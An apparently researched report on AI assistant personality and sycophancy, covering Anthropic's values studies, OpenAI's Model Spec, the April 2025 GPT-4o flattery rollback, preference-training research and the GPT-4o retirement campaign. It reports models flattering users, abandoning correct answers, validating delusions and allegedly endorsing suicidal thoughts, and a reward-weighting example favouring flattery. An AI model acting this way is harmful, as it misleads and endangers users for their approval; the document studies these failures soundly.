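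Keeping up a persona through 500 chat prompts is also easier than keeping it up in a product that people use for everything from poems to programming. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model could therefore be frank about the estranged brother and still gush over a business plan. (The opposite can happen too, as when the style of ChatGPT's Nerdy personality spread beyond its setting.)

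### The values Claude expresses in use

Anthropic has acknowledged that it cannot be certain a model will stick to the values it trains for, and has studied real conversations to check. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) identified 3,307 values in hundreds of thousands of conversations with Claude 3 and 3.5. A value here is any normative consideration that a reply states or demonstrates, such as encouragement or accuracy.

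Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, builds on that list. The researchers grouped the values into 339 broader ones and sampled 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. The sample included roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models and 20 languages. Claude marked each value as present or absent in each conversation. The researchers then looked for values that tended to appear together, after adjusting for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

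The four main axes found were deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution. Candour here means being open about uncertainty and limits, while execution means delivering a polished, confident result.

| Model | Main leanings, in standard deviations | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Warmth 0.17, deference 0.14, brevity 0.14 | Affirms the user's ideas, jokes, offers comfort |
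| Opus 4.6 | Rigour 0.10, deference 0.09, brevity 0.08 | Gets to the point and does only what the user asked |
| Opus 4.7 | Caution 0.24, depth 0.23 | Challenges assumptions, criticises work candidly, warns of risks unasked |

These differences are small. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are furthest apart on deference and caution, by 0.38 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no difference. Nobody could reliably identify the model from one conversation, but a regular user might well notice the difference. The results match what Claude users had already said, that Opus 4.7 hedges more than the others. Opus 4.7 also leans most towards candour, so some users may mistake an honest admission of doubt for the evasiveness they dislike in default answers.

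Claude's responses also varied by language, expressing the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic points out that someone who asks about a business plan in Hindi could therefore form a different opinion of it than someone who asks in Russian. The company did not choose this variation and does not know its cause. It may come from uneven training data, or Claude may be following the conversational norms of each language.

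The Decoder notes some weaknesses in the method. The four axes explain only about 15 per cent of the variation left after the adjustments. Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, assigned the labels, and Anthropic could not fully rule out that it labels some languages differently from others. The three models also differ in more than their character training, so the study cannot show that this training produced their values. Measuring how often Claude is encouraging also does not show whether it takes a side on an issue such as a tax, or which side it takes.

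### OpenAI's rules and Claude's constitution

OpenAI started closer to the policy of professing no views. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), published a month before Anthropic's account, presented the first draft of OpenAI's public rules for its models. By default, the assistant was to "assume an objective point of view" and not try to change anyone's mind.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about the flat Earth, and the assistant correctly replies that scientists agree the Earth is roughly a sphere. The user insists that it is flat. In the ideal reply, the assistant says that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it is not there to persuade the user. OpenAI ranked this above a reply that declined to agree and called the claim a misconception. OpenAI's preferred reply does not endorse the false claim, but it drops the subject as soon as the user objects. A model ranking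 the two replies by Anthropic's traits would probably have reversed the order. OpenAI asked for feedback on the rule behind this example in particular, because it was unsure how far a model should go to avoid reinforcing misinformation.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a revision with more emphasis on users' freedom to explore and debate ideas. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) described the assistant as "fundamentally a tool" and divided its rules into levels of authority. Context alone can override guidelines, the weakest level. As an example of why defaults are useful, OpenAI noted that political neutrality can conflict with helping a user who wants a debate. A user can therefore get a more opinionated assistant by asking for one.

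OpenAI rewrote the rules again in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises them around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes new guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what a user wants. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules. It now calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant", according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

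The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI cut back "Love humanity" and "be curious", which had been separate sections, along with a reference to kindness. Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake because OpenAI treated matters of character as style.

The new text addresses the motive behind sycophancy. OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", and equally against one that decides for itself what the user really wants. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they may regret it, but the decision remains theirs. This goes further than the flat-Earth example by allowing the assistant to say something unwelcome.

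Anthropic's current rules put more weight on character. Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude to read, and it is the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave. It uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom", partly because Claude learned from human writing and partly because some human-like qualities may be desirable in a model. Mowshowitz contrasts this with OpenAI's reliance on rules for action and thinks the October revision widened the gap. The two companies differ less on pleasing users. The constitution's warning against sycophancy and excessive engagement has much the same aim as OpenAI's warning about immediate approval.

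### Honesty and reach

Anthropic's case for having a model state its views assumes that the model has leanings whether or not it discloses them. Its study of conversations supports this, since the models expressed somewhat different values even after the researchers adjusted for what users had asked. Anthropic has also argued that human-like behaviour seems to be the default for assistants and that it would not know how to train one without it, so a model with no personality may not be an option. If a model has leanings anyway, users who know about them can allow for them, as readers do with a newspaper whose politics they know.

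But this works only if the leaning the model reports is the one that shaped its answer. Training a model to describe itself as frank may change the description more than the behaviour. Maiya and colleagues measured their models' choices instead of asking the models about their character, because earlier studies had found that models' self-reports only weakly matched people's impressions of them. Lindsey's observation about narrow contexts raises the same doubt. Researchers could check by asking a model where it stands on an issue, then looking for the same leaning in the summaries and advice it writes on that issue in several languages.

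An assistant that reports its views accurately can still spread them to too many people. Huang and colleagues warn that assistants' value judgements can shape people's decisions and worldviews. Someone who asks five friends whether to leave a job will probably hear several opinions, but everyone who asks the same model gets advice with the same tilt. If training makes the model recommend leaving five percentage points more often, and a million people ask, 50,000 more of them receive that advice. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says a core reason for having public rules is to avoid concentrating control over AI in a few hands.

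Anthropic's objection to middle views, that they impose a single outlook on everyone, also applies to any other view Claude states consistently. Broad traits reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a model trained to disagree with "extreme" views must get its idea of what is extreme from its training.

Neutral answers can also influence many people, because somebody has to decide which arguments belong in a balanced list, and a million people may then read the same list. OpenAI's compromise, a neutral default that context can override, also carries a risk. An assistant that infers from a user's history which opinions they would welcome could end up adopting the views of whoever is asking, which Anthropic called pandering.

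The risk in an assistant giving its own view depends on the question. A writer advised to cut a dream scene can try the chapter both ways and loses little if the model's taste is peculiar, so it is reasonable for the assistant to commit itself there. Users have no such quick test for advice about a vote or a tax, and a slight tilt across millions of conversations could matter a good deal. A neutral default is easier to defend on those questions, provided that the assistant does not claim to have no leanings.

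## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model and has since been retired. The new version was so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company's public rules already discouraged sycophancy at the time. OpenAI explained the failure in two posts, and journalists later interviewed its staff, so more is known about this case than about most changes to an assistant's personality.

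### From release to rollback

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then compared these in an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users. Staff called the winner HH. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily.

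HH combined several changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data among the changes. Another was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the combined model also did well on offline evaluations, fixed sets of test prompts that OpenAI runs before any user sees a model.

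Before a release, experienced staff also talk to the model at length, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them said that HH felt slightly off. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, heard that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022. In deciding on the release, OpenAI gave favourable numbers more weight than a few people's impressions.

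OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged more worrying behaviour, including validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

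On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But that version, which staff called GG, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT annoyingly sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

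OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison called the post "relatively thin", but thought it notable that OpenAI had published one at all. In the longer post, published on 2 May, OpenAI promised to change its release process by testing for sycophancy, treating personality problems as grounds for stopping a release even when A/B tests looked good, and sometimes letting volunteers try a model first. OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and to let users choose between several default personalities.

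The A/B test and the complaints came from different people in different situations, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other. The test averaged the reactions of a small group, most of whom may have enjoyed a compliment or ignored it. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, many of whom would also have seen screenshots of ChatGPT praising somebody else. People who read other users' conversations for the Social Sycophancy Scale disliked fawning too. Users may also enjoy being called insightful at first and tire of it within days. OpenAI has not published data that would distinguish between these explanations.

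### How a new reward can tip the balance

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each reply on several signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weights on these signals determine which replies training makes more likely. OpenAI believes that the changes in HH together weakened its primary reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The company did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen.

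A user plans to spend their savings on a van that sells hot soup at the beach. A frank reply points out that few people want soup in July and suggests hiring a van for one weekend first. A flattering reply calls the plan visionary. Suppose they score as follows:

| Reply | Main reward | Thumbs reward |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the main reward has a weight of 1 and the thumbs reward a weight of w, the totals are

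frank = 1.0 + 0.3w

flattering = 0.6 + 0.9w

The flattering reply scores higher when 0.6w is greater than 0.4, that is, when w exceeds two thirds. Thumbs ratings then account for more than 40 per cent of the total weight.

Now suppose that developers set w at 0.5. The frank reply still wins, 1.15 to 1.05. Suppose also that another team halves the weight of the main reward in the same update. That change would also be harmless by itself, since without the thumbs signal the frank reply would win 0.5 to 0.3. With both changes, however, the flattering reply wins 0.75 to 0.65.

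The margin is only 0.10 either way, but training can magnify it. If two replies start out equally likely and β is 20, then under the formula given earlier the frank reply appears 88 per cent of the time with the thumbs change alone and 12 per cent of the time with both changes, so a team that tested each change separately would have found nothing wrong.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a poor guide to the quality of advice like this because people give them right after reading. A user who rewards the word "visionary" today cannot withdraw the rating in September if nobody has bought the soup.

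This account is plausible, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's own teams reached a similar one, blaming the heavy weight given to exchanges that users had liked. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time. GG was also sycophantic before HH added the new thumbs reward, so the reward may have worsened a tendency that GPT-4o already had.

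### The case against human preferences

Researchers had suspected since at least 2021 that training on human approval would produce flattery. As evidence, later papers usually cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and showed that the problem was widespread. The assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it. When the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

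To look for a cause, the researchers analysed HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then used these features to predict the crowdworkers' choices, and was right for 71.3 per cent of the pairs held out from its training, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

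With everything else equal, any one feature changed a reply's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points, so even the largest advantage meant winning about 56 per cent of the time. The preference for compliments in the earlier example was about that size, and training could turn it into near-constant praise. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and crowdworkers also favoured truthful replies.

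Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 popular misconceptions. It scored a reply that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the error scored much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and used another reward model to pick the best. Crowdworkers usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably when the misconception was hard. Because they did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, their choices measure how convincing the replies were more than how pleasant it is to be told one is right.

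Stronger optimisation sometimes reduced sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, two of their three measures fell. Some forms of sycophancy did increase during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. The researchers therefore concluded that human preferences were only part of the cause, a qualification that many later papers omitted.

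### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested how much of the sycophancy arises earlier in training. They used three small open models, SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They tested every copy with SycEval for abandoned answers, ELEPHANT for personal advice, and an opinion test from 2022. The opinion test counts how often a model sides with the views in a user's self-description, where 50 per cent would be neutral.

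| Test | Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
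| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned model already had at least 92 per cent of the preference-trained model's score. Preference training raised the score in only four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, which became 11.7 points more likely to side with the user's opinions in its final training stage. That stage used rewards from automatic checks, not from anyone's preferences.

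Some individual effects are larger than the averages, however. One part of ELEPHANT uses posts from people who asked a Reddit forum whether they had behaved badly and were told that they had. Preference training raised the share of OLMo 3's replies that emotionally validated these people from 74.0 to 87.6 per cent, but lowered SmolLM3's share from 61.4 to 51.7 per cent. Preference training can evidently raise or lower validation quite a lot, depending on how it is done.

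The SycEval scores for the base models are also hard to interpret. The researchers showed these models a transcript that ended with the words "Revised Answer:", which suggests that a different answer should follow. A base model that changed its answer may only have been continuing the text in the most likely way.

Yang and colleagues then looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, and measured how far each dataset leaned toward agreeing. On average, fine-tuning data leaned about as far as preference data, and there was 7 to 43 times as much of it. The four datasets that leaned furthest were all for fine-tuning.

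This part of the argument is weaker. For two of the three models, the top dataset was ordinary mathematics problems, including one about Mr. Johnson taking his children to the pool. The researchers noticed that high-scoring data tended to contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so their measure may partly detect a pleasant tone. The number of examples also may not reliably show their influence, because preference training depends on the contrast between two replies. In all three model families, the chosen replies leaned more towards sycophancy than the rejected ones.

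Preferences may also have entered through fine-tuning. Larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training generated a sizable portion of the fine-tuning data. A small model that imitates them could learn to favor flattery because the larger models' raters did. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, and that larger models may behave differently.

### When agreement is deserved

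Users are often right, so raters who prefer agreement are not necessarily rewarding sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated warranted agreement from sycophancy. They drew on three preference datasets, using conversations in which the user made a claim. An AI grader judged whether each claim was valid and scored each reply from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (an explicit endorsement). It then marked agreement as inappropriate if the claim needed correction.

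The datasets were HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes, and Community Alignment. For Community Alignment, people in five countries chose between four replies, and the researchers split those four-way choices into pairs.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Only preferred reply wrongly agrees | Only rejected reply wrongly agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
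| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 6.6% | 6.5% |

People tended to prefer the more agreeable reply, but often when the user was right. Their preference for replies that agreed with a user who was wrong was much smaller, at about two percentage points in the first two datasets and practically zero in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter.

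Their figures are more consistent with that explanation than the small gaps suggest. The gaps are small mainly because both replies in a pair usually had the same fault or neither did. When only one reply wrongly agreed, raters chose it about 58 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and 55 per cent in Chatbot Arena. A reward model that learned this preference could produce a much stronger one in the assistant it is used to train. The wrongly agreeing replies may have won for other reasons, such as length or fluency, but a reward model could also fail to separate those qualities from agreement.

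Averages also hide differences between users, and the results depend a good deal on who chooses and what instructions they receive. In Chatbot Arena, where voters judge replies to their own prompts, the more agreeable reply won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. When users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, voters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. In Community Alignment, agreeable replies to the same kind of moral claim lost slightly more often than they won.

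The grader's reliability is also in doubt. It matched the majority of human labels on 92 per cent of 299 test items, but on the preference data, different AI graders agreed on only 71 to 78 per cent of replies when judging whether agreement was inappropriate. Under all three graders' judgements, people still preferred agreeable replies on average. The method also needs a claim that someone can check, so it cannot be used to judge whether praise for a poem is deserved. The researchers did not train a model on the preference data they graded.

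The researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy and had Claude Opus write criteria favouring or opposing each one for an AI judge to apply. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but for social harmony Claude told the judge to reward avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers used each judge to train a copy of Llama 3.2 3B. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to favour the values wrongly agreed 39.9 per cent of the time, against 36.9 per cent for those trained to oppose them. The gap grew throughout training and was positive for all 20 values. Twenty values picked at random had mixed effects. Replacing human raters with written criteria, as character training does, therefore doesn't guarantee less flattery.

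None of this rules out the thumbs reward as a cause of HH's sycophancy. Yang and colleagues studied where small models first acquire sycophancy, while OpenAI was updating a model that had already been through every training stage. A model can learn sycophancy from example replies and still become more sycophantic when developers reward approval more heavily. The three open models also learned preferences from fixed pairs of replies, while GPT-4o was rewarded for new replies it wrote during training, which gives a model more opportunity to discover what pleases people.

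The newer evidence undermines the idea that sycophancy comes mainly from users and that better preference data would remove it. Developers decided how much users' thumbs-up ratings should count, and they chose the examples from which the model learned to talk.

### Memory and context

OpenAI also suspected HH's changes to ChatGPT's memory, which can store details about a user for use in later conversations. The company said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

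Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, looked for such an effect in real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an assistant. They sent an average of 90 messages each, on topics from car repairs to heteroskedasticity. The chatbot kept each student's messages in a single continuous conversation.

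The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile (a summary of the student that a model had extracted from the history). A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

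| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the long conversation behind it, possibly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which the models may have treated as a request to be agreeable. The study did not test the profile and the instruction separately. Some models also became more sycophantic after reading conversations that contained nothing about the student, so knowledge of the user cannot explain those increases, which were 15 points for Llama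 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Jain and colleagues also examined a subtler form of sycophancy, in which a model frames information to suit the user's outlook. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each described possible government policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's history. Students rated how well each description matched their own politics. On average, the history made no difference to the ratings. But when a model could guess a student's politics very accurately, students rated the match a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when it could not guess at all.

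Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users and found a similar effect of profiles. A one-paragraph description of the user, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. GPT-4o's rate rose from about 28 to 46 per cent. A description of a different person had little effect, so the models were responding to a match between the profile and the message. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

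Unlike Jain and colleagues, they found that long unrelated material slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. Their material was questions about science, mathematics and coding, while Jain and colleagues used a mixture of factual and writing tasks. The two studies also used different models and measures. The invented users expressed their preferences more clearly than real people do, which probably exaggerates the effect of a profile.

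OpenAI's suspicion was therefore reasonable, although neither study can show what memory did in April 2025. Outside researchers cannot access ChatGPT's memory system, so Jain and colleagues built a simple substitute. Their results suggest that the kind of sycophancy test OpenAI promised to add can rank models misleadingly if it starts every conversation with an empty memory. Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sycophantic of the five models, but its sycophancy increased the most when it received a profile.

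## The withdrawal of GPT-4o and the Nerdy personality

In April 2025, users complained that GPT-4o flattered them too much. In August, when OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT, users demanded it back.

### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT the same day, without a notice period. Old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, explains that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to pick a model to suit each prompt, so that users no longer had to choose from a confusing menu. Developers could still use the old models through the API, which connects other software to OpenAI's models.

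Many users complained on Reddit, where Altman promised the next day to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. By 12 August it was available to all paying users. Altman called the sudden withdrawal a mistake and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* objected that requiring a $20 monthly subscription to use the model excluded many vulnerable people.

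Even subscribers who selected GPT-4o did not always get it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now had the warmth and creative support that GPT-4o's users had asked for, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Its defenders thought two weeks' notice was too short. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust".

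The campaign is still going. In October 2026, one supporter proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others could run it. The supporter compared this to asking for a finished dish without the recipe, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese article about the campaign. GPT-4o is also due to leave the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

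### What its defenders valued

One Reddit user wrote that GPT-4o had "a voice, a rhythm, and a spark" missing from every other model. Another relied on it for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt their work. Some people had named their assistant and did not believe it could survive a change of model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," wrote one user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026).

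Lai analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the nine days around the first removal. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, for example by calling it a friend, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Six per cent did both. More than half of the posts fitted none of the study's categories.

Wu's study covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and 61,846 posts in 38 languages. A language model sorted the posts and found an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o in 22,879 of them. A post could count towards two reasons.

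| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Conversational style and quality of replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

Of the posts that praised style, 42 per cent also mentioned trust or a relationship, and only 11 per cent gave no other reason. People may have enjoyed the style first and become attached later, or they may have praised it because they were already attached, and the posts don't show which. The sorting of posts is provisional. One human coder and five models agreed fairly well about the reasons in a sample of 200 posts, but Wu had not yet checked the other categories this way.

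Many users were angry about losing the choice itself. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai found the language of rights in 28 per cent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, against 15 per cent of other posts. Language of grief and betrayal was not clearly more common in posts about lost choice. The link with rights is partly a matter of wording, since complaining of being forced to switch is close to claiming a right to choose.

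Some people found GPT-4o's manner unique, while others found it formulaic. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* criticises GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3, for constantly using the construction "it's not X — it's Y". The column also describes an earlier funeral for Claude 3, which about 200 people attended in a San Francisco warehouse. One mourner wondered whether their whole personality came from listening to Claude 3 Sonnet. People can therefore become attached to an assistant without the particular kind of flattery that made GPT-4o notorious.

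### Critics and plaintiffs

Some critics saw users' affection for GPT-4o as a reason to withdraw it. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) calls chatbots' flattery "transparently phony" and argues that people who mourned a chatbot needed help that no chatbot could give. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model that responds well to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped that it would die soon.

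Shortly before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Altman was glad that ChatGPT had become less of a "yes man", but found it heartbreaking to hear from users who wanted the old behaviour back. Windows Central reports that some told the company nobody in their lives had ever supported them.

The most serious allegations come from lawsuits. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT isolated their son from his family and that his death was the predictable result of "deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

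In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI had not adequately tested the effects of its "sycophantic design". The cases were still at an early stage in August, when the judge approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, as reported in MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the people suing OpenAI, announced three more suits in October.

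These allegations will be difficult to prove. The plaintiffs may be able to show from chat logs that ChatGPT validated a dangerous belief, but it is harder to show what would have happened to the same person with a less agreeable assistant, or with none.

### What a vocal minority can show

The protests prove that some users valued GPT-4o for reasons that OpenAI had underestimated, since a few detailed complaints are enough to establish that. A company that compares models on coding and science questions could easily miss that someone writing a comic novel depends on an old model's timing.

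These studies cannot show how common such feelings are. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270, which averaged almost ten posts each. Anyone who used the hashtag was likely to want the model kept, and people who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to post. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found that reactions also differed greatly between Japanese and English posts, with some groups turning quickly to expressions of loss and others to protest, irony or humour.

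Some users may not have written their pleas themselves. In a post reproduced by Kellogg (2025), roon describes receiving many requests to restore GPT-4o that were "clearly written by 4o". A person can sincerely mean a message that a model drafted, but researchers who count words such as "soul" may be measuring the model's prose style as well as the user's feelings.

OpenAI's figure of 0.1 per cent also has problems. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimates that it represents about 100,000 people, based on 100 million daily users. But free users could no longer choose GPT-4o, so including them makes the model look less popular. If one user in twenty pays, 0.1 per cent of all users is 2 per cent of those who had the choice. Other users may have liked GPT-4o but never opened the menu, or given up after the system kept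 switching them to other models. The figure measures how many people sought out an old model that was no longer the default, which is a stricter test than asking which model they prefer.

Still, most users evidently kept using ChatGPT, which reached new daily highs after GPT-5's launch, according to Barchart. Altman estimated that "way under 1 percent" of users had an unhealthy relationship with the chatbot, but added that hundreds of millions of others had grown used to its support and validation. Those people might miss its warm replies even if they never joined a campaign.

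To help separate these explanations, researchers could show devoted GPT-4o users unlabelled replies from several models and ask which they preferred. If they consistently chose GPT-4o's, its manner mattered, but if they could not recognise it, habit and the loss of choice would probably explain more of the protest.

### Warmer models and a choice of personalities

OpenAI responded first by making the default warmer. In *GPT‑5.1* (2025), its announcement of a new model that November, the company promised a more conversational style and reported that the model's playfulness often surprised early testers. Users could also keep the default style or choose from seven others: professional, friendly, candid, quirky, efficient, cynical and nerdy. In December the company added separate controls for qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you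 pick the vibe*, a reviewer used them to make ChatGPT sound like anything from an HR representative to an overly dramatic friend.

The case for letting users choose how an assistant sounds is that their tastes differ. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, Simo argues on OpenAI's behalf that no single manner can suit more than 800 million people, and that the company should not decide for all of them. One reader replied that ChatGPT was "the Hobbes to my Calvin". The reader explained that it could be there at three in the morning, which left them with more patience for other people. OpenAI also appealed to autonomy when it retired GPT-4o, promising to treat "adults like adults".

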